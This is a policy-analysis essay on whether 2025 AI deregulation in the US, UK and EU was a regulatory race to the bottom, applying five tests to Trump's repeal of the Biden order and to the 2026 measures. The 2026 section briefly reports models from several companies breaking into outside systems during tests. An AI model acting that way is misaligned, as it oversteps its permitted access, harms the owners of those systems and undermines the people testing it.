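# The 2025 Deregulatory Turn in US, UK and EU AI Policy: Regulatory Competition or Domestic Politics?

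## What a regulatory race to the bottom is and how to recognise one

In 2025 the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union each stepped back from rules, or plans for rules, on artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic* describes that order as the most substantial federal attempt to regulate the technology, though one of limited effect. The British government removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute and put off a law it had promised. The European Commission, which drafts EU law, proposed to delay and trim the AI Act, the EU's main statute on the subject. In a regulatory race to the bottom, governments weaken their rules because other governments are weakening theirs. Whether that happened here depends on why each government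 acted, since governments can move the same way in the same year for unrelated reasons.

Regulatory competition is when governments set rules based partly on what rival governments do, to attract or keep mobile business such as factories, head offices or capital. It need not lower standards. A race to the bottom is regulatory competition in which governments weaken their rules in response to one another, until all have weaker rules than they would have chosen together.

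The idea of a race to the bottom comes from American company law. A company can get its charter, the legal document that creates it, from any US state and do business in all the others, so a state can write rules that please managers and earn fees from companies that never build anything there. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) traces the wider theory to this contest between states, which Delaware won. In 1974, the law professor William Cary described a "race for the bottom, with Delaware in the lead" (quoted in Magnuson, 2020, *The Race to the Middle*). Scholars later applied the label "Delaware effect" to factories that move to escape pollution rules, and then to competition between countries.

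*The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition* (Radaelli, 2004) describes how a race to the bottom works. One country lowers a standard on its own to attract capital or highly skilled workers. The others lose business, tax revenue and some of their skilled workers, so they lower their own standards too. The cycle leaves every country worse off than a joint agreement would have. This can happen even if no government is foolish or captured by industry, because each is making its best response to the others. Economists therefore describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players who each choose sensibly reach a result neither wanted.

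### A worked example

Take two governments, A and B. Each has strict rules and 2 units of investment. If one of them goes lax while the other stays strict, *m* units of investment move from the strict place to the lax one. Laxness also costs the government that chooses it *h* in harm: the accidents, frauds or injuries that the rule used to prevent, priced in the same units. The results are then:

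| | B stays strict | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays strict** | A: 2; B: 2 | A: 2 − *m*; B: 2 + *m* − *h* |
| **A cuts** | A: 2 + *m* − *h*; B: 2 − *m* | A: 2 − *h*; B: 2 − *h* |

If B stays strict, cutting takes A from 2 to 2 + *m* − *h*, a change of *m* − *h*. If B has cut, cutting takes A from 2 − *m* to 2 − *h*, which is also a change of *m* − *h*. So whatever B does, A gains from cutting if *m* exceeds *h*, and not otherwise. The same is true for B.

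Suppose each government starts at 2 and *h* = 1. If *m* = 2, a government that cuts alone ends at 3 and leaves its rival with nothing, so both cut. No investment then moves, and each ends at 1, with laxer rules and no new investment. If *m* = 0.5, a government that cuts alone ends at 1.5, which is less than it started with, so neither cuts. The rule does the same amount of good in both cases, and only the amount of business that would move differs.

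Governments act on the *m* they believe in, which may exceed the real one. Say the true figure is 0.5 but both governments think it is 2. Both cut and both end at 1. Because their rules are now equally lax, no investment moves, and neither government discovers that it had little to fear. A government that cut alone would soon find out, because it would end at 1.5 instead of the 3 it expected. Vogel and Kagan discuss a less visible version of the same error, which they call a "political drag". A government that fears losing competitiveness holds back from stricter rules that its citizens want, even where the fear is unwarranted. It repeals nothing but fails to pass new laws, and Vogel and Kagan concede that nobody can easily specify how much stricter the rules would otherwise have been.

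The other number, *h*, stands for what a government thinks a rule is worth, and people disagree about that. A government that believes a rule does more harm than good has a negative *h*, and it will cut the rule even if *m* is zero and no firm would move. An election can change *h* suddenly. If several countries elect governments that dislike the same kind of rule, all of them will deregulate, and an observer who sees only the results could easily mistake this for a race to the bottom.

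A race can also start from such a decision. Suppose A has an *h* of −0.5 and cuts for reasons of its own, while B still has an *h* of 1. B then gets 2 − *m* if it stays strict and 1 if it follows, so it follows whenever *m* is above 1. Competition caused B's cut but not A's. B ends at 1, while A ends at 2.5, which is more than it had when both were strict. B would therefore have to offer A something in return for going back to strict rules. Showing that the first mover had domestic motives does not settle whether there was a race, so the evidence has to come from the second and later moves.

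Real governments differ from A and B in ways that mostly slow a race down. They deal with each other year after year, and treaties already bind them in many fields. Radaelli objects that no government is as free to act as pure models of competition assume.

### How often races happen

The model shows that a race is possible, but how often the conditions for one hold is an empirical question. A remark by Congressman Barney Frank prompted the fullest attempt to answer it. In *Antitrust Regulation*, an account of her own research, Lamoreaux recalls a 2008 conference at which Frank, who later helped draft the Dodd-Frank financial reform, described how well businesses resisted new rules by claiming that the cost would drive them elsewhere. She asked whether he and his colleagues had any way to assess those threats, and he replied that they needed scholars' help with that kind of question.

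*Regulatory Races* (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, 2016), the survey that came out of this exchange, covers labour regulation, environmental protection, corporate governance, and banking and finance. It sets two conditions for a race. Firms must move across borders in response to differences in the costs and benefits of regulation, and governments must shape their rules to influence that movement. In the example, this means *m* must be large and governments must be acting on it. The survey found that both conditions hold only in rare circumstances.

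They found that political pressures inside each jurisdiction much more often produce a patchwork of different rules. They compare this to the sorting that the economist Charles Tiebout described in 1956, in which places offer different mixes of taxes and services and people settle where the mix suits them. Where rules did converge, the cause was more often deliberate harmonisation or imitation. Lamoreaux reports that even the most frequently cited race, the contest for company charters that New Jersey set off in 1889, is "to say the least, overstated".

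Radaelli reached a similar view twelve years earlier and gives more of the reasons. For firms, he cites a review of environmental regulation which concluded that such rules do not significantly deter investment. Companies choosing a site care about labour costs, access to markets, the existing industrial base and the risk of local opposition. Multinationals often find it cheaper to run every plant to the strictest standard they face. Companies also benefit from institutions at home, such as training systems and ties to suppliers, which they would lose by leaving. A firm that moves also gets the new location's whole legal and administrative system and its public services, so a change in a single standard rarely changes the decision.

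A study of insurance and road haulage in France and Germany, cited by Radaelli, found a good deal of policy change but very little regulatory competition, even though the European single market should have provided ideal conditions for a race to the bottom between governments. Under mutual recognition, a member state must admit goods and services that comply with another member's rules, which exposes its own firms to competitors operating under laxer rules.

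David Vogel, the political scientist who co-edited the 2002 volume, went further and predicted the opposite of a race to the bottom, which he called the California effect. Firms that want to sell in a large, rich and strictly regulated market must meet its standards. Once they have paid to do so, they have reason to want the same standards at home, where less prepared competitors would struggle to meet them. Radaelli judged that the evidence on balance favoured Vogel, but warned that the prediction holds only under certain conditions, including that the large market prefers strict rules. Vogel and Kagan note that rich countries may prefer laxer rules in finance and telecommunications, and export those.

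Still, the sceptical case has gaps. *Laws of Attraction* (Rao, Yue and Ingram, 2011) examined Walmart's choices among 3,179 American towns and other places within 25 miles of a boundary between a state with a right-to-work law, which lets employees of unionised firms decline to join the union or pay dues, and a state without one. Land and customers are much alike on the two sides. Walmart was more likely to propose new stores on the right-to-work side, and more likely to open them there despite protests. Unions had seldom tried to organise Walmart, so the law saved it little. Rao and colleagues instead interpret the law as a signal that a state is less likely to impose limits on store size, which Walmart feared more. Their result bears only on the first of the two conditions, since they did not study whether states passed such laws to win stores. Few businesses are also as mobile as a store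 that can serve the same shoppers from either side of a boundary.

Changing where a company is incorporated is even easier, because the move happens only on paper. Firms respond to law here too, though not always in the direction that the race story assumes. Eldar and Magnolfi, in *Regulatory Competition and the Market for Corporate Law*, studied incorporation decisions from 1995 to 2013 and found that most firms dislike laws that shield managers from takeovers and lawsuits. Nevada, which offers plenty of such protection, grew as a legal home mainly by attracting small firms.

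Some scholars never accepted the sceptics' conclusion. Writing about American environmental law in 1996, Swire granted that critics had made good points against the older race argument, but he still expected serious failures if the federal government dropped its minimum standards and left the states to compete. Radaelli himself reports that a research programme at the Max Planck Institute in Cologne documented cases of competitive deregulation, including policies on which standards would otherwise have been higher. The common finding that few races occur comes partly from places where a federal minimum or a treaty already limited how far standards could fall. None of the four fields that Carruthers and Lamoreaux surveyed is AI, so their work gives little reason to rule out a race there, though it does justify demanding evidence before calling something a race.

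### Other reasons why governments move together

A race is only one possible explanation for similar moves in several countries. Political scientists still commonly use the list of explanations that Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) drew up in *Introduction: The International Diffusion of Liberalism* to explain why so many countries privatised state companies, opened their financial markets and became democracies in the late twentieth century. They start from a null hypothesis, an assumption that stands until evidence overturns it, that each government decides independently because of its own elections, parties, lobbies and institutions. Anyone who claims that governments influenced each other must first show that these domestic factors alone cannot account for when they acted.

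Simmons and colleagues contrast this baseline of independent domestic politics with four ways in which one government's choice can affect another's. One is competition, which includes the race to the bottom. They add requirements that the simple model leaves out. The policy must be able to shift investment or exports fairly soon, because politicians will not give up a rule they like for a gain that arrives in twenty years. Governments must also know who their competitors are. The pressure is between economic equals, so a country should react most to others that could host the same firms or sell the same goods, and less to a much larger economy.

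Coercion occurs when a government changes its rules because a more powerful one threatens a penalty, such as tariffs, or offers a reward, such as market access. To show it, a researcher has to identify the more powerful government, establish that it wanted this particular change, and find out how it applied pressure. The evidence is stronger if the governments that gave way were the ones that depended on it most. A coerced government fears what another state will do to it, rather than what firms will do, as in competition. The two can look very similar from the outside, because in both cases a government cuts a rule it would have preferred to keep.

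Learning means that a government changes its rules because experience has changed its view of what works. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2007), a later review by the same three scholars, makes explicit that this experience may be foreign or the government's own. A regulator that finds a law unworkable and asks to amend it is learning. Learning can be recognised by evidence of success or failure that precedes the change. The lesson may be wrong, since governments attend to the cases they happen to know about and to the most striking successes.

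Emulation means copying a policy because it has become fashionable or respectable, without weighing the evidence that it works. A government may do this because experts recommend the policy or because countries it regards as peers have adopted it. Emulation can be hard to separate from learning. In the Simmons collection, Chang Kil Lee and David Strang studied cuts in public employment in rich countries and found that governments acted on evidence that smaller public sectors helped growth and heavily discounted evidence that larger ones did. Which evidence they accepted depended on which policy was in fashion. Magnuson describes something similar among American states, which he calls a race to the middle. States adopt rules that many others already have because companies know them, their effects are on record, and a state in the mainstream is less likely to provoke federal intervention.

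A common shock, such as a fall in world prices, a recession or a sudden technical advance, can move several governments in the same direction without any of them responding to the others. Simmons and colleagues point out that governments still have to decide how to respond to a shock, and they may watch each other while they decide.

Simmons and her colleagues did find competition among developing countries, which became much more likely to sign treaties protecting foreign investors once their main competitors for trade and investment had signed. Duane Swank found that other countries followed the United States after it reformed its corporate taxes in 1986, and that those whose economies most resembled the American one followed most closely. He attributed this to competition for investment. He had earlier found little sign that mobile capital was weakening the welfare state. The two results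 are compatible because competition can change a tax that companies compare across borders without changing the rest of a country's policy.

These mechanisms also occur together, as Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett acknowledge in the book version of their essay. A government may face a threat from a stronger state, have doubts about its own law and worry about investment at the same time.

### Two kinds of race

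The term "AI race" is confusing because it covers two motives for cutting rules. One is investment competition, in which a government weakens rules to attract companies, data centres or capital from other places. The other is strategic rivalry, in which a government weakens rules so that its own firms advance faster than a rival state's, whether or not any firm would relocate. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) is about strategic rivalry. It describes governments that drop safeguards for fear that China or the United States will dominate AI.

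The same arithmetic applies to strategic rivalry if *r*, the value a government puts on its firms being ahead, replaces *m* in the example, and the rival loses as much as the leader gains. Each government cuts if *r* exceeds *h*, and if both cut, neither gets ahead. Strategic rivalry can therefore produce a downward spiral too, and possibly a worse one, because *r* may be very high for a government that thinks its security is at stake.

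Investment competition and strategic rivalry require different evidence. Countries compete for investment only if firms can leave, whereas Washington might want to free American developers from rules so that they outpace Chinese ones even if none intends to move to China. The rivals also differ. Countries compete for investment mainly with places that offer similar conditions, often their allies, while a strategic rival is an adversary, and an ally's progress may even be welcome. A British minister worried about losing a laboratory to California and an American official worried about Beijing can both say that their country must not fall behind in the race, but only the minister is engaged in regulatory competition. Competition for export markets falls between the two. Simmons and colleagues count it as regulatory competition because a rule that raises costs can lose sales to foreign rivals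 even if the factory doesn't move.

### Five tests

Five questions help to separate a race from its alternatives in a particular case.

| Test | Question | For a race | Against a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Could firms escape the rule by moving? | The rule binds a firm only where it is based or builds, and moving is cheap | The rule applies wherever the firm is based, or leaving costs too much |
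| Aim | Did officials act to influence where firms go? | Officials weighed investment they might win or lose to named places | Officials had other purposes, such as fixing an unworkable rule or keeping a campaign promise |
| Sequence | Did the change answer a rival's move, or had the government planned it before? | The government dropped a settled policy after a competitor cut | Drafts or manifestos with the same change predate the rival's move |
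| Content | Did the cut fall on rules that bear on mobile business? | The cut removed costs for firms that had a choice of location | The cut changed names, public bodies or duties on firms that cannot leave |
| Counterfactual | Would it have happened had rivals stood still? | Supporters at home had failed until the foreign example arrived | Supporters at home already had the votes and the will |

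Mobility depends on the industry as well as on the law. Debora Spar and David Yoffie, whose argument Vogel and Kagan summarise, hold that multinational firms push standards down mainly when four conditions are met together: their products or main inputs are largely the same everywhere, costs differ considerably across borders, they have sunk little money into their present site, and moving is cheap. The form of the rule matters at least as much. Radaelli's example is competition law, which applies to any company that harms competition in a country, wherever the company has its headquarters, so a company cannot escape it by moving abroad. But a firm can escape a rule on how it must run its plant by moving the plant to another country. A firm can also avoid rules tied to a market by declining to sell there. Threatening to do so may influence a government too, but a firm that carries out the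 threat gives up its customers in that market, which costs it far more than relocating.

A finding of low mobility is strong evidence that competing for investment is unsound policy. It is weaker evidence about governments' motives, since they can act on a mistaken belief about mobility, and it has no bearing on strategic rivalry.

Evidence of aim is the easiest to find but the least reliable. Ministers announcing almost any cut will mention competitiveness, because doing so is easy and offends few people. Carruthers and Lamoreaux observed, in an earlier draft of their survey quoted by Rao and colleagues, that races "are much clearer in theory and political rhetoric than they are in reality". A speech about winning investment should therefore count for less than an internal estimate of how much investment a rule would drive away, or a bargain in which a named company got a specific concession.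 Officials' stated aims also help to distinguish investment competition, where the message is "build here", from strategic rivalry, where it is "beat them".

The order of events can rule out competition more easily than it can prove it. If a government planned a cut before its rival acted, the rival's act did not cause the plan, although it may have sped it up or enlarged it. An exception is anticipation, since a government may react to a rival's election result before the new leaders have signed anything. If the cut came afterwards, competition is only one possible explanation, because learning, emulation and coercion all produce the same order of events. *Local Policy Choice*, a survey of research on local governments, lists others, including yardstick competition, in which voters judge their own leaders by what neighbouring ones deliver. Looking at who followed first can help distinguish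 investment competition from coercion. The first to respond should be places that bid for the same firms if the cause is investment competition, and those with most to lose from the stronger state's displeasure if it is coercion.

What a government cuts is often better evidence of its motives than what it says. A government trying to attract developers of advanced AI would be expected to reduce the burden on those developers. If it instead reduces the burden on hospitals, schools or small local firms, which won't move abroad, it probably had another motive. The Walmart study is a reason not to apply this test too mechanically, since a company may care about a law that costs it nothing because of what the law suggests about future treatment. A purely symbolic change could in principle be used to attract investment, but anyone making that argument needs some evidence that investors noticed.

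The most important question is whether the government would have made the same cut without foreign pressure, and researchers can only approach it indirectly. One way is to look at what else the government was doing. A new administration that strips back environmental, financial and AI rules in the same few months probably dislikes regulation in general, and a rival's AI policy adds little to the explanation. Another is to look at comparable places that faced the same foreign pressure and kept their rules or added new ones. The history of the proposal is often the best guide. If an industry had asked for the same change for years and won it only within months of a foreign cut, the foreign cut probably contributed. It probably did not if a party had campaigned on the change before any rival moved, even if ministers later said they needed to keep up.

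## The US repeal of the Biden order and the AI Action Plan

The United States moved first, when Trump revoked Biden's October 2023 Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can bind companies only where Congress has already given the president power over them, and the next president can cancel it with a signature.

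### What the Biden order required of companies

Most of Order 14110 assigned tasks to the federal government. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classes the order as applying mainly to government in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The main exception was section 4.2, where Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to make companies report to the federal government.

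This duty applied to "dual-use foundation models", powerful general-purpose models that could also serve dangerous ends (Federal Register, 2023). A company building one, or planning to, had to report to the government its training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how it protected those weights from theft. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model, including tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or find and exploit flaws in software.

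Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. A cluster counted if it could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second, and at that rate it would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

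Section 4.2 required companies to disclose information, but it set no standard that models had to meet in testing and gave the government no power to block their release. Some of the information was reaching governments anyway. TIME reported during the 2024 campaign that most leading AI companies had promised at a summit in Seoul to share safety-testing information voluntarily, so repeal might have little immediate effect on national security.

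Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models with hacking potential, and to make their foreign resellers verify their customers' identities. Biden only told the Commerce Department to propose rules for these duties. By the time he left office, the department had proposed rules on both the reporting duties and the cloud duties but had finalized neither. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner counts these two as the order's only principal categories of regulation on AI and cloud companies. His think tank is close to the Democrats, but the order's text supports his count.

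Opponents had some reason to expect more regulation, because Biden had also told officials to work out how to make the government's voluntary guidelines on AI risk at least partly compulsory for operators of critical infrastructure. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes Order 14110 as having "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". That description is fair, and "foreshadowed" implies that the regime had not yet arrived.

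### From the repeal to the Action Plan

Trump cancelled the order along with a long list of other Biden measures. According to the US Code notes reprinted by CustomsMobile, the repeal is paragraph 2(ggg) of Order 14148, which makes it the fifty-ninth entry in the list.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which replaced Biden's policy with one to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). He told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under the old order and to have the agencies suspend, revise or rescind anything that obstructed the new policy. He gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and asked for an action plan within 180 days. Fortune (2025) noted at the time that the order did not name the existing policies that were hindering AI development.

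On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing advanced models, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) tasks CAISI with making voluntary agreements with developers and leading tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI remained within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

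Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* includes a statement welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. The centre's list of tasks supports the statement on testing for dangerous abilities, which continued, but supports Carvao on much else. The centre also gained a mission to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The change of name removed no legal duty from companies.

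The Action Plan followed on 23 July. Its three pillars are faster innovation, more infrastructure, and diplomacy and security abroad. Rubin, Damle and colleagues (2025), lawyers at Latham & Watkins, point out that it is not formally binding, so its items are recommendations that agencies still had to carry out.

The deregulatory items under innovation mostly direct officials to look for rules to cut. The White House would ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI, and the budget office would work with every agency to revise or repeal those that did so unnecessarily. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection, would review investigations begun under Biden and seek to undo past settlements that "unduly burden AI innovation". NIST would remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its voluntary risk guidelines.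 Other items put pressure on states with strict AI laws. This part of the plan names no federal regulation of AI for repeal apart from the order that Trump had already revoked, and few such regulations existed.

The infrastructure pillar is more specific. It proposes exempting many data-centre projects from environmental review, extending a fast-track permit process to them, exploring a nationwide permit under the Clean Water Act and opening federal land for construction. These proposals could matter much more to a company building data centres than the end of the reporting duty. But the laws involved are environmental laws that apply to builders of all kinds, not AI safety rules.

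The table separates the duties that Trump removed from those that had never taken effect.

| Measure under Biden | Position in January 2025 | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers report training, security and test results | Applied under provisional thresholds; permanent rule unfinished | Trump revoked the order behind it |
| Owners report very large clusters | Applied under provisional thresholds; permanent rule unfinished | Trump revoked the order behind it |
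| Cloud companies report foreign customers and have resellers check identities | Proposed only | Trump revoked the instruction to propose it |
| NIST risk guidelines | Voluntary | Still voluntary; White House wanted some topics removed |
| Budget office memoranda on government AI | Bound agencies, not developers | Budget office replaced them with looser ones |
| Safety institute's testing | Voluntary | Continued under a new name |

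The plan also kept or added measures that are not deregulatory. It calls for government research into why models behave as they do and how to control them, a stronger science of model evaluation, and investment in biosecurity. One heading in its third pillar commits the government to being "at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models". The plan also placed a new demand on companies, since the government was to buy large language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". Trump signed an order to that effect at the launch. Caleb Withers, commenting in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), said he did not envy the officials who had to apply this requirement, because people disagree about what counts as bias and the First Amendment may complicate matters.

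### A campaign promise

Trump promised to repeal the order soon after Biden signed it. The Washington Times (2024) quotes him telling a rally in Iowa in December 2023 that he would cancel it "on Day One" and ban the use of AI to censor Americans. The Republican Party (2024) included the promise in its July 2024 platform, calling the order "dangerous" and accusing it of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The platform's paragraph on AI mentions no foreign country. It comes just after a promise to end a "crackdown" on cryptocurrency, and the platform also promises to cut regulation of energy, cars and business in general.

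On the test of sequence, Trump had promised the repeal more than a year before it happened, and it had been party policy for about six months. Both pledges came before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its January 2025 model, so the model could not have prompted them. As for the counterfactual, Trump already wanted the repeal, and once elected he could carry it out without votes in Congress or a foreign example.

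The parties' leaders were further apart than their voters. TIME reported a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The wording favored the careful answer, but nothing in the poll suggests that Republican voters were demanding repeal. Some conservatives objected to Biden's use of an executive order. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, called the repeal pledge a backlash against Biden's attempt to make AI law "by executive decree".

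Industry pressure is another domestic explanation, and some evidence supports it. TIME reported that trade groups had campaigned against the order since its introduction. In December 2023 the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz attacked regulation of "math, FLOPs and R&D", alluding to the order's computing thresholds, and said his firm would back candidates who agreed. In June 2024 Trump said that "tech guys" in California had given him $12 million and that they had never done so before. Fortune (2024) noted that his running mate, JD Vance, had ties to Silicon Valley figures who wanted less regulation of AI. The money Trump described became public six months after the Iowa pledge, so it is better evidence that an alliance formed around the pledge than that donors bought it.

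Companies had a more formal opportunity in March 2025, when the government collected comments for the Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's submission, which warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google's, which described a global competition that policy decisions would settle. These submissions may have influenced the plan, but they cannot explain the repeal, which happened two months earlier. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collects the industry's praise for the plan, including from Anthropic, which welcomed the focus on infrastructure and on federal use of AI.

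### Dominance and China

Strategic rivalry is much more prominent in the 2025 documents than in the campaign promise. Order 14179 uses the word "dominance" but names no rival. The Action Plan, whose full title begins *Winning the Race*, opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, which it compares to the space race. Its energy section contrasts American generating capacity, which has stagnated since the 1970s, with China's fast-growing grid. Other parts propose testing Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, countering Chinese influence in international bodies and tightening controls on chip exports.

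Some of these measures fit the motive of competing with China well. Faster permits are a sensible response if officials believe that electricity limits how fast AI advances and that China can build power stations more quickly. It is harder to see how removing climate change from a voluntary guideline helps the US compete. That change and the ban on bias in government purchases come directly from the domestic dispute that produced the platform.

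Companies and politicians can also use rivalry to argue for things they want for other reasons. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that they do, because firms prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer simple stories. In 2024, for example, Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, complained to TIME that Biden's order put burdens on small businesses, then warned that over-regulation could cede America's edge to "competitors like China". Rivalry and lobbying are hard to treat as competing explanations here, since the lobbyists were arguing from rivalry. A better test of how far officials believed the argument is whether they would restrict American firms when national security seemed to require it, and in 2026 they did.

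### No sign of firms leaving

If the US had deregulated to compete for investment, its officials would have feared losing companies to a laxer country or hoped to attract them from a stricter one. Order 14179 contains no sign of either motive. Neither the Action Plan's introduction nor its pillar on innovation, where the cuts to AI regulation appear, mentions any company that had left, had threatened to leave or might come.

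The AI Action Plan comes closest to a regulatory competition argument in its infrastructure pillar, which complains that environmental permits and other rules make it "almost impossible" to build data centres, chip factories and power plants in the United States fast enough. The plan also aims to restore American chip manufacturing. Both passages concern where companies build, but the permitting complaint is about speed and does not mention any other country competing for the data centres.

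The White House warned about China, but it did not warn that laboratories were preparing to leave the United States, and nobody suggested that OpenAI or Google might move to China. Such an omission is weak evidence in many documents, but it counts for more here because the White House had nothing to lose by giving that warning.

It is also hard to say which laxer country the companies would have moved to. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology regulation at Oxford, told TIME in 2024 that Biden's order was in step with developments in Britain, the EU, Canada, South Korea, Japan and Singapore, so American officials had no foreign cut to match. The mobility test leads to the same conclusion, since the reporting duty required paperwork from companies spending vast sums on computing, and moving a laboratory would have cost far more than complying. In the terms of the worked example, *m* was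 close to zero. American policy could still put pressure on other countries, as A's cut did on B, and the test of that is what Britain and the EU did next.

### What changed in 2026

The 2025 policy lasted about fifteen months in its original form. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model strikingly good at breaking into computer systems. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He told officials to set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities, with the head of the National Security Agency deciding which models were advanced enough to qualify. Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under the order, these provisions cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing.

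An earlier draft had allowed 90 days for the review. PPC Land reported that Trump put off signing it after objections from industry and from the venture capitalist David Sacks, his former AI adviser. According to EDUCAUSE's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, the companies argued that a longer review would slow product releases. So the complaint that helped shorten the review was about delay, with no mention of moving abroad.

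The administration soon went beyond the voluntary scheme. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had requested. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Conner, who describes these events for the Center for American Progress, calls the result licensing in all but name. His description is plausible, because a company that has seen a competitor lose its product will think hard before refusing a government request. The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. On 9 September a group of organisations called for its release in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public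 Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

Then came a run of incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into outside systems during tests. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that they accepted:

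- controls on what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking
- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess them
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that problems get fixed

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continued to oppose, though the text does allow that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord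 only "a start", while Sacks treated the job as done.

On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed dates for the companies' pledges. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have a board committee hold a first compliance review by the same date. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

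### Partial reversal or the same policy

*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the June directives as a turn to a "more cautious, custodial stance" after a period when companies were fairly free to act as they chose. PPC Land goes further, describing Order 14409 as restoring the safety review that Trump had abolished. This overstates the resemblance to Biden's order, which never provided for a review before release.

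| | Biden's reporting duty (2023) | Order 14409 (June 2026) | Accord (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above a computing threshold | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Frontier models of six companies |
| What companies provide | Information, including test results | Access to the model before release | Internal controls, outside audits, board oversight |
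| Legal force | Compulsory | Voluntary | Voluntary |

This is a partial reversal of policy. The administration that scrapped a requirement for companies to submit test results now asks them for the models themselves, and in June it used export law to pull two models. The legal approach has hardly changed, since Trump still rejects both licensing and new legislation, so the companies' promises will hold for as long as they and the White House want them to.

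The substantive change shows that a government can tighten its control over AI companies while still believing it is in a race with China. The simple model of strategic rivalry allows for this if *h*, the harm that a rule prevents, comes to exceed *r*, the value of being ahead. After Mythos, officials had reason to raise their estimate of *h*, which makes this a case of learning. But preventing harm and staying ahead may also have stopped conflicting. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Order 14409 treats AI as both a strategic asset and a means of attack. If a model can break into American networks, keeping it from adversaries is part of competing with them, and a restriction no longer means giving up an advantage.

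The absence of a new statute matters more for regulatory competition. A minister in another country comparing statutes in late 2026 would still find no general federal law on AI safety in the United States, and could still cite that as a reason to regulate lightly at home. A company deciding where to build its next model would also have to consider that the federal government took two products off the market in June 2026 without any new law.

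## The federal campaign against US state AI laws

Since Congress has passed no general law on AI, most of the binding AI rules in the United States come from the states. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 159 AI laws that states enacted in 2025 alone. Republicans in Congress, and then Trump himself, tried to stop such laws. The AI Action Plan's pressure on states with strict laws was part of that longer effort.

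The states are also a good place to look for a race to the bottom, which requires firms that move in response to rules and governments that write rules to influence where firms locate. A company that moves from California to Texas keeps its currency, its American customers and its federal regulators, and its engineers don't need visas. A move to London or Paris would disrupt most of this. If fear of losing AI firms makes governments cut rules anywhere, it should do so in US states first.

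The test has a weakness because many state AI laws protect the state's residents wherever the company is based. A company that moves to Texas avoids California's income tax but must still follow a California rule on selling chatbots to Californians. That alone may keep such laws from starting a race, however easily companies can move.

### From the moratorium to Order 14365

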